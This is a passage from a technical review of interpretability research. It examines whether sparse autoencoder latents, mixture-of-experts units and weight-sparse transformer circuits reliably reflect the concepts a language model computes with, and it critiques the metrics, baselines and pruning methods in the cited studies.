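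Training also affects how latents depend on each other. In *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders*, Farnik, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained two SAEs together, one on the input to a multilayer perceptron and one on its output. They added a penalty on the derivative of each output latent with respect to each input latent, which pushes each output latent to depend on only a few input latents. With 32 latents active on each side, each token has up to 1,024 of these connections. The researchers could make the connections much sparser in trained transformers than in random ones. This finding, which they call preliminary, concerns how the network uses its concepts, which a list of words in the text can't show.

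### Freezing part of the SAE

Korznikov and colleagues ran the opposite experiment, with a trained model and partly random SAEs. They report that these SAEs match fully trained ones, scoring 0.87 against 0.90 for interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 for predicting concepts and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing the model's answers. However, the first score in each pair comes from the partly random version that did best on that measure, and the versions differ a lot in how random they are.

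In the frozen decoder, each latent's direction stays at its random starting value while the encoder learns as usual. In the frozen encoder, the decoder learns while the encoder weights stay random, so those weights and a learned threshold determine what each latent responds to. In the soft-frozen decoder, the directions start out random and can rotate only up to a fixed angle. The table gives results for BatchTopK SAEs with 73,728 latents and an L0 of 160, trained on one layer of Gemma-2-2b.

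| Version | How far directions can turn | Explained variance | Predicting a concept from one latent | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | Any angle | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 37° | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 26° | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 18° | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| Frozen decoder | 0° | 0.43 | 0.67 | 0.56 |
| Frozen encoder | Any angle | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

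The 0.87 for interpretability comes from the soft-frozen decoder, which is far from random because each latent can turn up to 37° from its random starting direction. In a space with 2,304 dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.02, but turning 37° can raise a latent's similarity to almost any concept's direction to about 0.6. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance of any latent starting within 37° of a given concept's direction, close enough to line up with it exactly, is below 1 in 10³¹⁵. However, a partial match may be enough to score well.

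The editing scores suggest that letting the decoder turn matters. The researchers try to change one fact about a subject without changing others, for example making the model place Paris in Japan while still saying that its people speak French. They copy some latent values from "Tokyo" to "Paris", and train the choice of which latents to copy. The score averages how often the intended fact changes and how often the other facts stay the same, so an edit that did nothing would score about 0.5. The frozen decoder scores barely more than that, at 0.56, while a decoder that can turn just 18° scores 0.68.

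The same reasoning weakens the evidence from ties in other layers. In a later layer of Gemma and in a layer of Llama-3-8B, every version, including the fully trained SAEs, scored between 0.48 and 0.53. The random versions matched the trained ones there because the edits hardly worked for either.

Freezing the decoder doesn't test whether a latent's selectivity is random, because the encoder determines when the latent fires. Both the interpretability score and the concept-prediction test depend only on when latents fire and how strongly. It is therefore unsurprising that the frozen decoder scored 0.67 on the concept-prediction test, or 0.69 when the researchers drew its directions to resemble real activity.

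The frozen encoder is a better test of random selectivity, and it did clearly worse. Only about 30% of its latents scored above 0.7 for interpretability, where guessing would score 0.5. Across all frozen versions, layers and models, the fully trained SAEs were significantly better in 30 of 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for predicting concepts and 20 of 30 for editing. Each version had only three training runs. "Match" is too strong a word for these results, but the margins are small enough that a good score alone is weak evidence of what an SAE has learned.

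### What random weights can do

The frozen encoder closely resembles the fly's mushroom body in having random input weights and a learned output, although each latent has 2,304 inputs instead of about six. The comparison suggests that some units in such a layer would look selective by chance, and 30% of them did. It also suggests that pooling would help, and predicting a concept from the five best latents instead of one raised the frozen encoder's score from 0.64 to 0.73. But the fully trained SAE gained more, from 0.72 to 0.85, so the benefit of pooling is not specific to random units.

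The frozen encoder also benefited from taking its input from a trained language model. This model already gives similar activity to texts with similar meanings, so even a random direction tends to pick out related texts, as Bolukbasi and colleagues found in BERT.

*A neural algorithm for a fundamental computing problem* (Dasgupta, Stevens and Navlakha, 2017) used the fly circuit's random expansion and sparse activity to search for similar items, such as images. This method found close matches more accurately than a standard technique called locality-sensitive hashing. The items were already lists of numbers in which similar items had similar values, so the random layer only had to preserve that similarity.

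In *Can a Fruit Fly Learn Word Embeddings?*, Liang, Ryali and colleagues (2021) trained a similar circuit on ordinary text, with a separate input for each word. With these inputs, "doctor" is no closer to "nurse" than to "piano", so random weights would give all three unrelated codes. The circuit instead learned its input weights from which words appear together, and its sparse codes performed comparably to established word vectors on tests such as judging word similarity.

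A random SAE encoder can inherit similarities that the language model has already learned. Heap and colleagues removed those similarities by randomizing the language model, and the SAE's units then responded mostly to individual words.

### Do two SAEs find the same latents?

If SAEs find a model's true concepts, two SAEs trained on the same model should find the same ones. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of SAEs that differed only in their random starting weights. They paired the latents of one SAE with those of the other to maximize overall similarity, once using the encoder weights and once using the decoder weights. They counted a latent as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

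In a small Pythia model, two SAEs with 32,768 latents shared 42% of them. In Llama 3 8B, two SAEs with 131,000 latents shared 30%. The shared fraction fell with SAE size and rose with longer training.

This agreement is poor for a list of true concepts but far above chance, since random directions in a space this large would almost never reach a similarity of 0.7. It is also better than in the fly, where a Kenyon cell generally has no counterpart in another fly. So training from different starting points produces many latents that match across runs.

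The rest could all be real concepts if the model has more concepts than an SAE has latents, and each SAE finds a different selection. Paulo and Belrose trained nine SAEs. If each SAE drew its latents at random from one large pool of concepts, and any two shared 42%, a latent from one would be missing from all eight others only about 1% of the time (0.58⁸). But about 35% of latents appeared in only one SAE. Either the pool contains many concepts that SAEs rarely find, or many of these latents don't correspond to a concept.

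There is some support for both. The latents that fired least often tended not to be shared by any other SAE, which fits the artificial data, where SAEs missed the rare concepts. Unshared latents had less accurate labels on average, but some had very good ones. One such latent fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label scored 0.87 out of 1. The nearest latent in the other SAE responded to fragments of words, and its label scored 0.56.

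Agreement between SAEs doesn't prove that they found the right concepts, either. SAEs with a ReLU and a penalty on total activity agreed with each other more than TopK SAEs did, but only TopK SAEs recovered many of the planted concepts. One possible reason is that absorption lowers the penalty, so different SAEs trained with that penalty could learn the same distorted latents.

### Are the metrics or the units at fault?

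The random comparisons mainly discredit the metrics. If a random network or a partly random SAE gets nearly the same average score as a fully trained one, the score can't show that an SAE has found concepts the model learned. Good reconstruction can't show this either, since SAEs reconstructed most of the artificial data while missing over 90% of its concepts.

These results don't show that trained latents are meaningless. Heap and colleagues explicitly reject that conclusion, and using their entropy measure, they found latents in a trained model that had no equivalent in the random ones. A latent's label can still be justified if the latent passes a test that a random counterpart fails. For example, researchers can turn the latent up, as Bricken and colleagues did with their Arabic latent. They point out that an SAE is trained without information about how later parts of the model use the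 activity it learns from. If the model then writes about the concept on the label, the match can't be just a by-product of patterns in the input text. The "trainers" latent in an untrained network would fail this test because that network can't write about anything.

An SAE does not, however, provide a complete list of a model's concepts. On the artificial data, common designs can miss most of the known concepts, and among the nine SAEs, one training run leaves out interpretable latents that appear in another. If a reviewer searches an SAE for a latent about deceiving users and finds none, the model may still represent that concept. Training several SAEs would improve the odds of finding it, but a rare concept could be missing from all of them.

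## Are units cleaner in models with many experts and few active?

The experts in an MoE are part of the model, whereas a sparse autoencoder's latents may differ from the units the model computes with. Researchers have asked whether sparse routing makes individual neurons inside an expert cleaner, and whether a whole expert stands for one thing. The evidence is better for cleaner neurons than for single-concept experts.

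### Less superposition in toy models

Chaudhari and colleagues built MoE versions of the small networks that Elhage and colleagues had trained to compress and rebuild artificial concepts. In a dense network, which always runs in full, any two concepts can interfere. In the MoE version, each expert has its own small set of dimensions, so two concepts can interfere only if the same expert represents both.

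They measured superposition as the number of concepts per dimension. For an expert with *m* dimensions and weight matrix *W*, this is $\|W\|_F^2/m$, where $\|W\|_F^2$ is the sum of the squared weights. A concept's weights have a squared length of about 1 if the expert represents it fully and 0 if the expert ignores it, so the sum roughly counts the concepts. Three unit-length arrows in a plane give 3/2, or 1.5, and any value above 1 means superposition. For a whole MoE with *k* active experts, the measure becomes

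$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_e p_e\,\frac{\|W^e\|_F^2}{m}$$

where $p_e$ reflects how much the router uses expert *e*.

The main comparison used 100 equally important concepts and gave every network 20 dimensions in total.

| Network | Dimensions per expert | Active experts | Share of experts active |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 20 | – | – |
| 4 experts | 5 | 1 | 25% |
| 10 experts | 2 | 2 | 20% |
| 20 experts | 1 | 5 | 25% |

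The dense network had the most concepts per dimension, and the number fell with each row down the table. Chaudhari and colleagues conclude that sparser routing reduces superposition. But the share of active experts is nearly the same in all three MoEs, so the comparison shows the effect of having more, smaller experts.

The measure may also explain part of the trend. The paper describes $p_e$ both as the probability that the router uses an expert and as the expert's average weight in the output. With *k* active experts, the probabilities add up to *k*, but the weights add up to 1. If the researchers used the weights, dividing by *k* would make the result *k* times too small, and this error would grow down the table as *k* rises from 1 to 5. Their other experiments avoided this problem by using one active expert. Most experts in those experiments still showed less superposition than the dense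 network.

The cleaner networks were also less accurate. The dense network had the lowest reconstruction loss at every level of concept sparsity, by about 0.03 to 0.08, although the gap narrowed as the number of experts grew. The MoEs tended to represent only about one concept per dimension, while the dense network represented more. With 20 dimensions, an MoE would therefore represent about 20 of the 100 concepts. An auditor would find those easier to separate but would be unable to find the rest.

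Chaudhari and colleagues use "more monosemantic" to mean less superposition, not one neuron per concept. Suppose an expert with two neurons represents one concept as (0.71, 0.71) and another as (0.71, −0.71). The expert has one concept per dimension, and the concepts don't interfere because their directions are at right angles, but each neuron still responds to both concepts.

In 100 of these toy networks, each with ten experts and trained from ordinary random starting weights, 461 of the 1,000 experts had no clean concept, meaning one represented free of superposition, and 387 had exactly one. The router used those 387 experts for about 10% of inputs overall, 18% of inputs that contained their clean concept, and 67% of inputs in which that concept was the only one present. It therefore didn't use them for most inputs in which their clean concept appeared alongside others.

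### Probing single neurons in real models

Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, tested real language models with *k*-sparse probing, where *k* is the number of neurons used, not the number of active experts. For each concept, they collected 5,000 tokens, half of which had the concept. They ranked the neurons in a layer or expert by how much their average activity differed between the two halves, and kept the top *k*. They then trained a simple classifier on those neurons, using three-quarters of the tokens, and measured its F1 score on the rest. A concept has a good detector of its own if one neuron does nearly as well as 64, and is spread over many neurons if the score climbs slowly as *k* grows.

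They probed six MoEs and six dense models for 58 concepts: 16 parts of speech, 12 elements of LaTeX (a typesetting language for mathematics), 20 elements of computer code and 10 properties of the text, such as containing a digit. Single neurons in the MoEs often scored close to the best that any number of neurons achieved. Single neurons in the dense models did clearly worse, and the gap was largest at *k* = 1.

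Total size does not explain the gap. OLMoE-1B-7B has about 7 billion parameters but uses only about 1 billion on each token. It scored higher than OLMo-7B, a dense model from the same family that uses all 7 billion. Sparser routing was also associated with better scores. Mixtral-8x7B, which activates 2 of its 8 experts, did better than dense models but noticeably worse than Qwen3-30B-A3B, which activates 8 of 128. The six MoEs also differ in size, design and training data, so this trend is weaker evidence than an experiment that changed only the routing would be.

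### How much of the score comes from the router?

The probes for an expert used only the tokens that the router had sent to it. This is reasonable for false positives, since an unselected expert doesn't run and its neurons can't fire wrongly on the other tokens. But the test doesn't count instances of a concept that the router sends only to other experts. Suppose a neuron identifies adjectives perfectly among its expert's tokens, but the expert receives only 20% of all adjectives. The neuron's F1 is 1 on those tokens and 0.33 on all tokens.

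The filtering can also make the test too easy. Herbst and colleagues describe balancing the sample before filtering it, but not rebalancing it afterwards. If 90% of the sampled tokens that reach an expert are adjectives, always answering "adjective" gives an F1 of 0.95 without looking at any neuron. A high score might then show only that the router had already separated out the concept.

The researchers then reported the best layer or expert for each concept, which favors models with more candidates. Sparse routing also leaves fewer tokens per expert, so each candidate's score is noisier. The table shows how large the combined effect could be if every candidate is right 80% of the time, tokens spread evenly over the experts, and the researchers chose the best candidate by its score on the test tokens.

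| Model | Candidates | Test tokens for each | Likely score of the best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (dense) | 36 layers | 1,250 | 82% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 256 experts | 312 | 86% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 6,144 experts | 78 | 95% |

Sparser routing seems to help even though all the candidates are equally good. The real bias is probably smaller, because most experts would be far worse than 80% at detecting any given concept. Scoring the chosen expert on a third set of tokens would remove the bias.

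Probing also starts from a concept and looks for a neuron, so it can miss a rare second concept that the same neuron responds to. The result would still help a reviewer search for a known concept. But 42 of the 58 concepts are patterns that a text search can find, and we don't know whether concepts such as deception or harmful intent also get their own neurons.

### How many concepts must one expert handle?

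The identity for concepts per unit gives a rough estimate of how many concepts each expert handles. Suppose a layer handles 10,000 concepts. If each concept activates as many experts as the router allows, the average expert handles a number of concepts equal to 10,000 times the routing sparsity. But a token can carry several concepts, and the router might send each to a different expert. The last column shows the more favorable case where each concept uses only one expert.

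| Model | Experts per layer | Active | Concepts per expert, using all active experts | Concepts per expert, using one expert each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral-8x7B | 8 | 2 | 2,500 | 1,250 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 32 | 4 | 1,250 | 313 |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 64 | 8 | 1,250 | 156 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 128 | 8 | 625 | 78 |

OLMoE has twice as many experts as gpt-oss-20b and twice as many active, so the value in the fourth column is the same for both. With eight active experts, a layer would need 80,000 experts to reduce that value to one. Even then, if concepts were assigned to experts at random, 42% of the experts in use would handle more than one concept, as with the storage locations in Kanerva's memory.

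An expert can handle hundreds of concepts and still be coherent. For example, "medicine" could include 600 narrower concepts, and an expert that handled exactly those would be easy to label.

### Do an expert's concepts belong together?

In *RouterInterp*, Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026) tested whether concepts that share an expert are related. They used SAE latents as stand-ins for concepts and looked for the latents that best predict when the router selects each expert.

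The router gives every expert a score. Expert *i* is selected if its score $h_i$ exceeds $\tau_i$, the *k*-th highest score among the other experts, so the margin $m_i = h_i - \tau_i$ shows how close it is to being in or out. A latent with activity $z_f$ and direction $d_f$ contributes approximately

$$c_{if} = z_f\, d_f \cdot \nabla m_i$$

to this margin, where the gradient gives the effect of a small change in the layer's input. The researchers averaged the positive contributions over tokens that went to the expert and subtracted the average over tokens that did not. They assigned each latent to at most one expert and kept the 20 highest-scoring latents for each.

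A language model described these latents, and the researchers sorted the descriptions into about 50 clusters by meaning. If an expert had one coherent domain, its 20 latents should all fall in one cluster. If the latents were random and the clusters equally large, they would fall in about 16.6 clusters on average (50 × (1 − 0.98²⁰)). In the deepest layer tested of each model, an expert's latents fell in an average of 11.3 clusters in gpt-oss-20b and 10.8 in OLMoE.

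By this measure, experts are mixed but not completely arbitrary. The figure for chance is probably too high, because real clusters differ in size. If five of the 50 clusters each contained a tenth of the latents, chance would give about 13.4. But even a coherent expert's latents might not all fall in one cluster. Medicine might span several of the 50 clusters, and an expert that closes brackets would have latents for mathematics, code and quotations. Shuffling the real latents among the experts would give a better estimate of chance, and grouping latents by what the expert does with them would be a fairer test of experts with a single function.

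Some experts respond to inputs that are hard to explain by any shared function. One expert in gpt-oss-20b responds to words for injuries, such as "bruised", to code and mathematical notation, to the ends of brand names, and to electronic components such as diodes. Lasy and colleagues describe another that responds to spices and to instructions in the C programming language.

Lasy and colleagues also ran about 10 million tokens from 16 sources through gpt-oss-20b. A few experts were strongly skewed toward one source, such as computer code or scientific papers, but most received the sources in roughly their overall proportions. In one layer, a classifier predicted the router's choices with an F1 of 0.79 from all 128 latents active on a token, but only 0.28 from a single latent. Lasy and colleagues take this as a sign of polysemantic experts, but the same pattern would appear if an SAE had split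 a coherent domain into many narrow latents.

The paper suggests two reasons why training might mix unrelated topics. First, topics that seldom occur together can share an expert's weights without much interference, which is the usual argument for superposition applied to experts. Second, the balancing term in training requires the router to keep experts equally busy, so if a batch of text covers only a few topics, the router has to spread each one over many experts. The paper does not test either explanation directly.

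### Routing follows the model's internal geometry

A router computes its scores by multiplying the layer's input *h*, called the hidden state, by a matrix *P*. The scores for two tokens therefore differ by $P(h_1 - h_2)$. If the hidden states are nearly the same, the scores are too, and the tokens will usually go to the same experts. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick confirmed this in five models in *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs* (2026).

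Tokens that go to the same expert may have very different hidden states. OLMoE's hidden state has 2,048 dimensions, and the router reduces it to 64 scores, so tokens can differ in many ways that don't change the scores. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick conclude that explaining what experts specialize in is at least as hard as explaining the hidden states, which researchers have not managed even for dense models.

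A word's hidden state depends on its context, so the experts it uses do too. In gpt-oss-20b, "apple" in everyday text and "apple" in computer code use similar experts in the first layer and increasingly different ones later. *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts* (2026) reports that in a model with 8,192 experts, "bank" after "muddy river" and "bank" after "central" shared only 14% of their experts in the first layer. These are only two examples, but they show why a label based on a list of words would not predict routing well.

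Experts may not follow the subject of a text either. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick ran 60 language models' solutions to 30 competition mathematics problems through three MoEs. Two models' solutions to the same problem shared about 60% of their most-used experts, roughly the same share as one model's solutions to different problems.

A model can also use different experts for reading and writing. In the late layers of gpt-oss-20b, a difficult exam question and a passage about the history of Wimbledon activated nearly the same experts while the model was reading. As the model wrote its answer to the exam question, the experts it used diverged from those for the passage. Keeping only 12 of the 32 experts in each of the last two layers raised the model's loss on prompts by less than 10%, but raised its loss on generated answers much more. Testing only on prompts could easily make the other 20 experts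 seem unimportant.

In *The Illusion of Specialization*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) ran multiple-choice questions from nine domains through three MoEs and found that the same few experts dominated across domains. In the layers they highlight, a "standing committee" of two to five experts ranked near the top in almost every domain and received between 30% and 70.5% of the total routing weight. Words such as "which", "suppose" and "the" repeatedly activated committee members, while technical terms were spread over many other experts. The researchers suggest that the committee handles grammar and reasoning and the remaining experts supply specialized knowledge.

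The method may exaggerate how dominant these experts are. By default, the researchers recorded routing at the last token of each question. Multiple-choice prompts often end the same way whatever the subject, which should produce similar hidden states and therefore similar routing. This might also explain how a few experts can take most of the weight in models trained to use their experts evenly, since the balancing term applies to all tokens, not just the last. The study's supplementary results on ordinary web text would be better for measuring the committee's share.

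When the researchers switched off the committee in one layer of DeepSeek-V2-Lite, the share of correct answers fell from 39% to between 3% and 12%, depending on the layer. In more than a third of cases, the model gave no answer. The researchers acknowledge that they did not compare this with switching off random experts, or experts that the router uses as often as the committee. The test shows that the committee matters, but not that it has a special role in reasoning.

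### Clean neurons inside mixed experts

An expert can cover unrelated topics even if each of its neurons stands for one concept. Each OLMoE layer has 65,536 neurons, of which 8,192 belong to the experts selected for a given token. The dense model OLMo-1B also has 8,192 neurons per layer. A layer of OLMoE could therefore give each of 10,000 concepts its own neuron, but a layer of OLMo-1B could not. Each OLMoE expert would then contain about 156 of these single-concept neurons on average, and their concepts need not be related. An expert with one neuron for bruises and another for diodes would look polysemantic when examined as a whole.

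Chaudhari and colleagues describe an extreme version of this arrangement, in which every possible combination of concepts has its own expert. Each expert has enough dimensions to represent its concepts without superposition, but none stands for a single concept. The design is also impractical, because with 100 concepts and five present at a time, it would need more than 75 million experts.

Lasy and colleagues make the same distinction between what an expert's weights represent and what makes the router choose it. Their results therefore don't contradict what Herbst and colleagues found about neurons. The two groups, which both tested OLMoE, do disagree about whole experts. Herbst and colleagues think most experts perform a narrow task, such as closing brackets in LaTeX, that a one-sentence label can describe.

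The disagreement comes partly from the choice of examples. For each expert, Herbst and colleagues took the 40 texts, from a sample of 2 million tokens, in which the expert's output multiplied by its routing weight was largest. A typical OLMoE expert processes about 250,000 of those tokens, so the examples show only its strongest activity. A language model wrote a label from 20 of the texts, and another used the label to tell ten of the remaining texts from ten that belonged to other experts. Most labels had an F1 above 0.8, compared with 0.67 for answering "yes" every time.

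Lasy and colleagues applied the same labelling method and tested the labels on a wider range of texts, 15% of which contained tokens routed to the expert. Those labels had an average F1 of 0.31 for OLMoE, compared with 0.26 for always answering "yes". The group's own labels, which can list several unrelated topics, scored 0.60. They also used different language models and a stricter scoring prompt, so the weaker examples don't account for the whole drop. Both groups could be partly right if an expert's strongest outputs serve one task but most of its ordinary outputs do not.

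Herbst and colleagues also tested whether labelled experts influence the model's output. They chose 30 OLMoE experts and used each expert's label to write 20 prompts meant to make it promote a particular word. In most cases, the expert was among the eight that contributed most to that word. But OLMoE activates only eight experts per layer, so any selected expert that contributes positively will be in the top eight. On prompts written for other experts, the router left the expert out 80% of the time, compared with the 87.5% expected for a randomly chosen expert. The more informative results are how often the router selected an expert on its own prompts and how often that expert ranked first.

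Their argument that experts perform narrow tasks rather than cover broad domains has a similar weakness. They grouped the vocabulary into 10 to 5,000 clusters and measured how much the words each expert promotes differ from its layer's average. In late layers, the difference was much larger with 5,000 clusters than with 10. Some increase is almost guaranteed, because merging small clusters into large ones can hide differences but can't create them.

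A better test would sample an expert's tokens in proportion to how often it processes them, then group the sampled tokens by how the expert changes the model's prediction. If the expert made one kind of change for most of the sample, it would have a coherent function even though the tokens span a mixture of topics. Lasy and colleagues leave open whether experts group inputs this way.

Combinations of experts might be easier to interpret than single experts. OLMoE can select eight experts from 64 in about 4.4 billion ways, so a set of experts could identify a concept even if each member handles many others. *Path-Constrained Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) examined the sequence of experts that a token passes through across layers. Some sequences mostly processed punctuation, and others processed people's names, verbs such as "said" or expressions of time. As with any sparse distributed code, an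 auditor would have to monitor combinations instead of individual units.

### Hundreds of thousands of tiny experts

If an expert contains only one neuron, the neuron and the expert are the same unit. *Mixture of A Million Experts* (Xu Owen He, 2024) describes a layer called PEER with 1,048,576 single-neuron experts, of which only 128, or 0.012%, are active on each token. Even if each of 10,000 concepts used as many as 128 experts, each expert would be used by only about 1.2 concepts on average.

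Scoring a million experts separately for every token would be slow, so PEER gives each expert a key made of two halves. Each half comes from its own list of 1,024, and every possible pair belongs to one expert. The router also splits its query into two halves, and an expert's score is the sum of the match scores for the two halves. The router therefore compares the query with only 2,048 half-keys. It finds the best 16 in each list, forms the 256 possible pairs and selects the top 16. Eight of these searches run in parallel, which gives 128 active experts.

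Because of this shortcut, the router can't select experts independently. Suppose one search selects both the expert with half-keys A and B and the expert with half-keys C and D. Experts AD and CB have the same total score as AB and CD, so at least one of them must score at least as high as the weaker of the two selected experts. Unless there is a tie, that expert will be selected too, even if its neuron is unrelated to the input. The neuron has its own input weights and may still not fire, but a reviewer can't infer an expert's concept from its selection alone.

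Xu Owen He varied the number of experts while keeping 128 active. The table shows the model's perplexity, a measure of how poorly it predicts text, and the number of concepts per expert, assuming 10,000 concepts in total. The last column converts his measure of how unevenly the router uses experts into the share of experts that would give the same score if the router used them equally and ignored the rest.

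| Experts | Activity fraction | Concepts per expert | Perplexity | Equivalent share in equal use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16,384 | 0.78% | 78 | 23.47 | 74% |
| 65,536 | 0.20% | 20 | 22.55 | 64% |
| 262,144 | 0.05% | 4.9 | 21.47 | 52% |
| 1,048,576 | 0.012% | 1.2 | 20.64 | 35% |

Adding experts improved the model's predictions, so extreme sparsity does not necessarily hurt performance as it did in the toy networks. At a fixed training budget, PEER also had lower perplexity (16.45) than a dense model (18.31) and an MoE with 128 large experts (17.12) on the same kind of text. But the experts were used less evenly as their number grew. Nearly all of the million experts were active at some point, but some far more often than others, and these may respond to many more concepts than the average suggests. Activating more experts at once also generally improved predictions, so a designer who cares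 only about performance has a reason to make the layer less sparse.

These experiments used relatively small models in which PEER replaced one middle layer. The paper measures performance and how evenly the router uses the experts, but not whether any expert stands for one concept.

Park, Ahn and colleagues (2025) designed *Monet* to have monosemantic experts. It has 262,144 experts per layer, but its total number of parameters grows only with the square root of the number of experts, which is possible only if experts share parameters. The units an auditor would inspect are therefore much less independent than the same number of separate experts would be.

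Park and colleagues report that different experts hold mutually exclusive knowledge. An outside exposition of *Monet* gives Python code, biology and toxic text as examples, and describes selectively removing such abilities by switching off experts. This is evidence that groups of experts have a causal role in these abilities. It doesn't establish that each expert has one meaning, since a "biology" group could contain thousands of experts that each mix several unrelated parts of biology. A progress report on a project that builds on PEER and Monet, *a research bet on sae like expert architectures*, still treats monosemantic units as a goal.

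Another design, MoE-X, tries to make neuron activity sparse within larger experts. In *Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable*, Yang and colleagues (2025) treat the whole MoE layer as one very wide layer of neurons, most of which are inactive on any token, and design the router to favor the experts whose neurons are most sparsely active. In tests on chess and ordinary text, they report better perplexity than GPT-2, a dense model from 2019, and higher interpretability scores than SAE-based approaches. Repeating the measurements on an untrained MoE-X would show how much of its advantage comes from concepts it learned, since SAEs on random networks can also get high interpretability scores.

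## Do the labels of sparse units match what they do, and do they help an audit?

Most interpretability scores measure whether a label predicts when a unit is active, and Korznikov and colleagues found that partly random SAEs can score nearly as well as trained ones. An auditor also needs to know whether the unit affects the model's output in the way its label suggests. This is hard to trace in an ordinary transformer, where each neuron has thousands of connections, but should be easier in one where each neuron has only a few.

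### Circuits in weight-sparse transformers

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained small models of this kind on Python code. After every training step, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. They gradually kept fewer, until only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero in the sparsest models.

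The activity in these models is much less sparse than the weights. Up to a quarter of the values at each point in the network can be nonzero, and the researchers found that making the activity too sparse made the models worse overall. Like Kenyon cells, the neurons have few inputs, but they can be active much more often.

Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two possible next tokens. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit (a set of units and the connections between them) that could still do it. Their pruning method learns an on/off switch for every unit by minimizing the task error plus the number of units left on. Switching a unit off fixes it at its average value over the training data, which is called mean ablation, so the unit carries no information about the current input.

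The circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model that predicted code equally well. When the researchers ablated only the circuit for a task, performance on that task collapsed.

One circuit closes strings. A Python string that opens with a double quote must also close with one, and the same goes for single quotes. The model does this in two steps:

1. An early layer computes two numbers for each token. The first is positive for any opening quote. The second is positive for a double quote and negative for a single one.
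2. A later attention head uses the first number as its key and the second as its value. Its query is constant, so it always attends to the opening quote. It copies that token's value to the current position, where the sign determines which closing quote the model predicts.

The whole circuit has 12 nodes and nine connections. Its four main components have 41 connections to the rest of the network, so most of their connections are not used for this task. Gao and colleagues checked the nodes on the full training data and found that some, but not all, were exactly monosemantic.

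Another circuit determines whether to close a list with one bracket or two. One attention head averages an "open bracket" signal over all the tokens so far, and a second head detects whether the average is high enough for a nested list. The weakness of this method is that the average also depends on the length of the context. In a context of 20 tokens, one open bracket gives an average of 0.05 and two give 0.1. In a context of 60 tokens, two open brackets give only 0.033, less than one gives in the shorter context.

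The researchers therefore predicted that the model would fail to close long nested lists properly, and it did. They also made it close a flat list with two brackets by putting an unmatched bracket in an earlier comment. These tests are stronger evidence for the explanation than the circuit's small size, because the full model made the predicted mistakes. Dense models of similar ability also failed on long nested lists.

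Gao and colleagues estimate that a weight-sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as a dense model of the same ability, partly because current chips are built for dense matrices. They don't expect weight-sparse models ever to be as efficient as dense ones. Interpreting each circuit by hand took about a day, and they chose three that looked simple. In more complex tasks, concepts were often still spread over several nodes that also did other things.

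They suggest training a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with learned maps that translate activity between the two. In an early test, they changed the "quote type" channel in the sparse model and translated the change into the dense model, which became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quote. If this works for harder concepts, auditors could use a sparse model to study a narrow behavior such as deception in a dense one.

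### Can pruning invent a circuit?

Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, cite a replication showing that circuits in sparse models can be unfaithful, meaning they don't reflect how the full model does the task. The replication used models trained on simple stories. It mostly confirmed that sparse models have smaller circuits, and these circuits looked interpretable but failed several further tests.

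In the original task, the model had to choose "he" or "she" to match a name. The first test replaced this with a nonsense task, in which the right answer was "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. Training on stories shouldn't teach a model this rule, yet pruning found a circuit that followed it more than 95% of the time. This circuit had about 30 nodes, compared with about ten for the real task. Pruning can therefore produce a behavior by removing selected parts of the model.

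The replication also compared individual nodes before and after pruning. One node responded to male names in the full model and to female names in the pruned one. An attention head that focused on the name in the full model spread its attention evenly in the pruned model. The pruned circuit still worked because the only nodes left for the head to copy from responded strongly to names.

A third test used sentences such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged him", where the pronoun refers to the first person. The pruning data always paired a man with a woman, so a circuit could choose the right pronoun either by matching the first name's gender or by choosing the opposite of the second's. When both names had the same gender, the full model still chose correctly 81% of the time, so it can't have relied mainly on the second rule. Of 100 pruning runs from different random starting points, 77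 reached the target accuracy, but many of those produced circuits that almost always chose the wrong pronoun when the genders matched.

These tests set deleted nodes to zero, whereas Gao and colleagues set them to their average values, a method called mean ablation. According to the replication, using averages might have given more faithful circuits, but with about 100 nodes for a task as simple as choosing a pronoun. Gao and colleagues had argued that mean ablation was unlikely to make a model look more interpretable than it is, because unnatural activity should usually harm performance. But a search over which of thousands of nodes to keep can find the rare combinations that help. One researcher who commented on the replication had seen similar problems elsewhere and recommended deleting random or deliberately unfavorable sets of nodes instead of always deleting everything outside the circuit.

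The criticism applies to the pruning method and leaves open whether sparse weights make a model easier to understand. It doesn't affect the bracket predictions, which Gao and colleagues tested on the unpruned model. An auditor should rely more on a circuit that predicts new mistakes in the full model than on one that is only small and accurate.

### Labels for single weights

In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) tried to label individual weights across the whole training distribution, without choosing a task or pruning the model. They set one weight to zero, found the tokens where this most changed the model's predictions, and gave the passages containing those tokens to a language model. The language model wrote up to 100 short Python functions, each a guess at where the weight matters.

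To score a guess, they restored the weight only on the tokens where the guess applied, then only on the other tokens. Suppose removing the weight everywhere raises the loss by 10 units. Restoring it where the guess applies cuts the increase to 2, so the guess accounts for 80% of the effect. Restoring it everywhere else cuts the increase only to 9, so 10% of the effect lies outside the guess. The score is the lower of 80% and 100% − 10%, which is 80%. A weight passes if its best guess scores at least 75% and applies to no more than half of all tokens.

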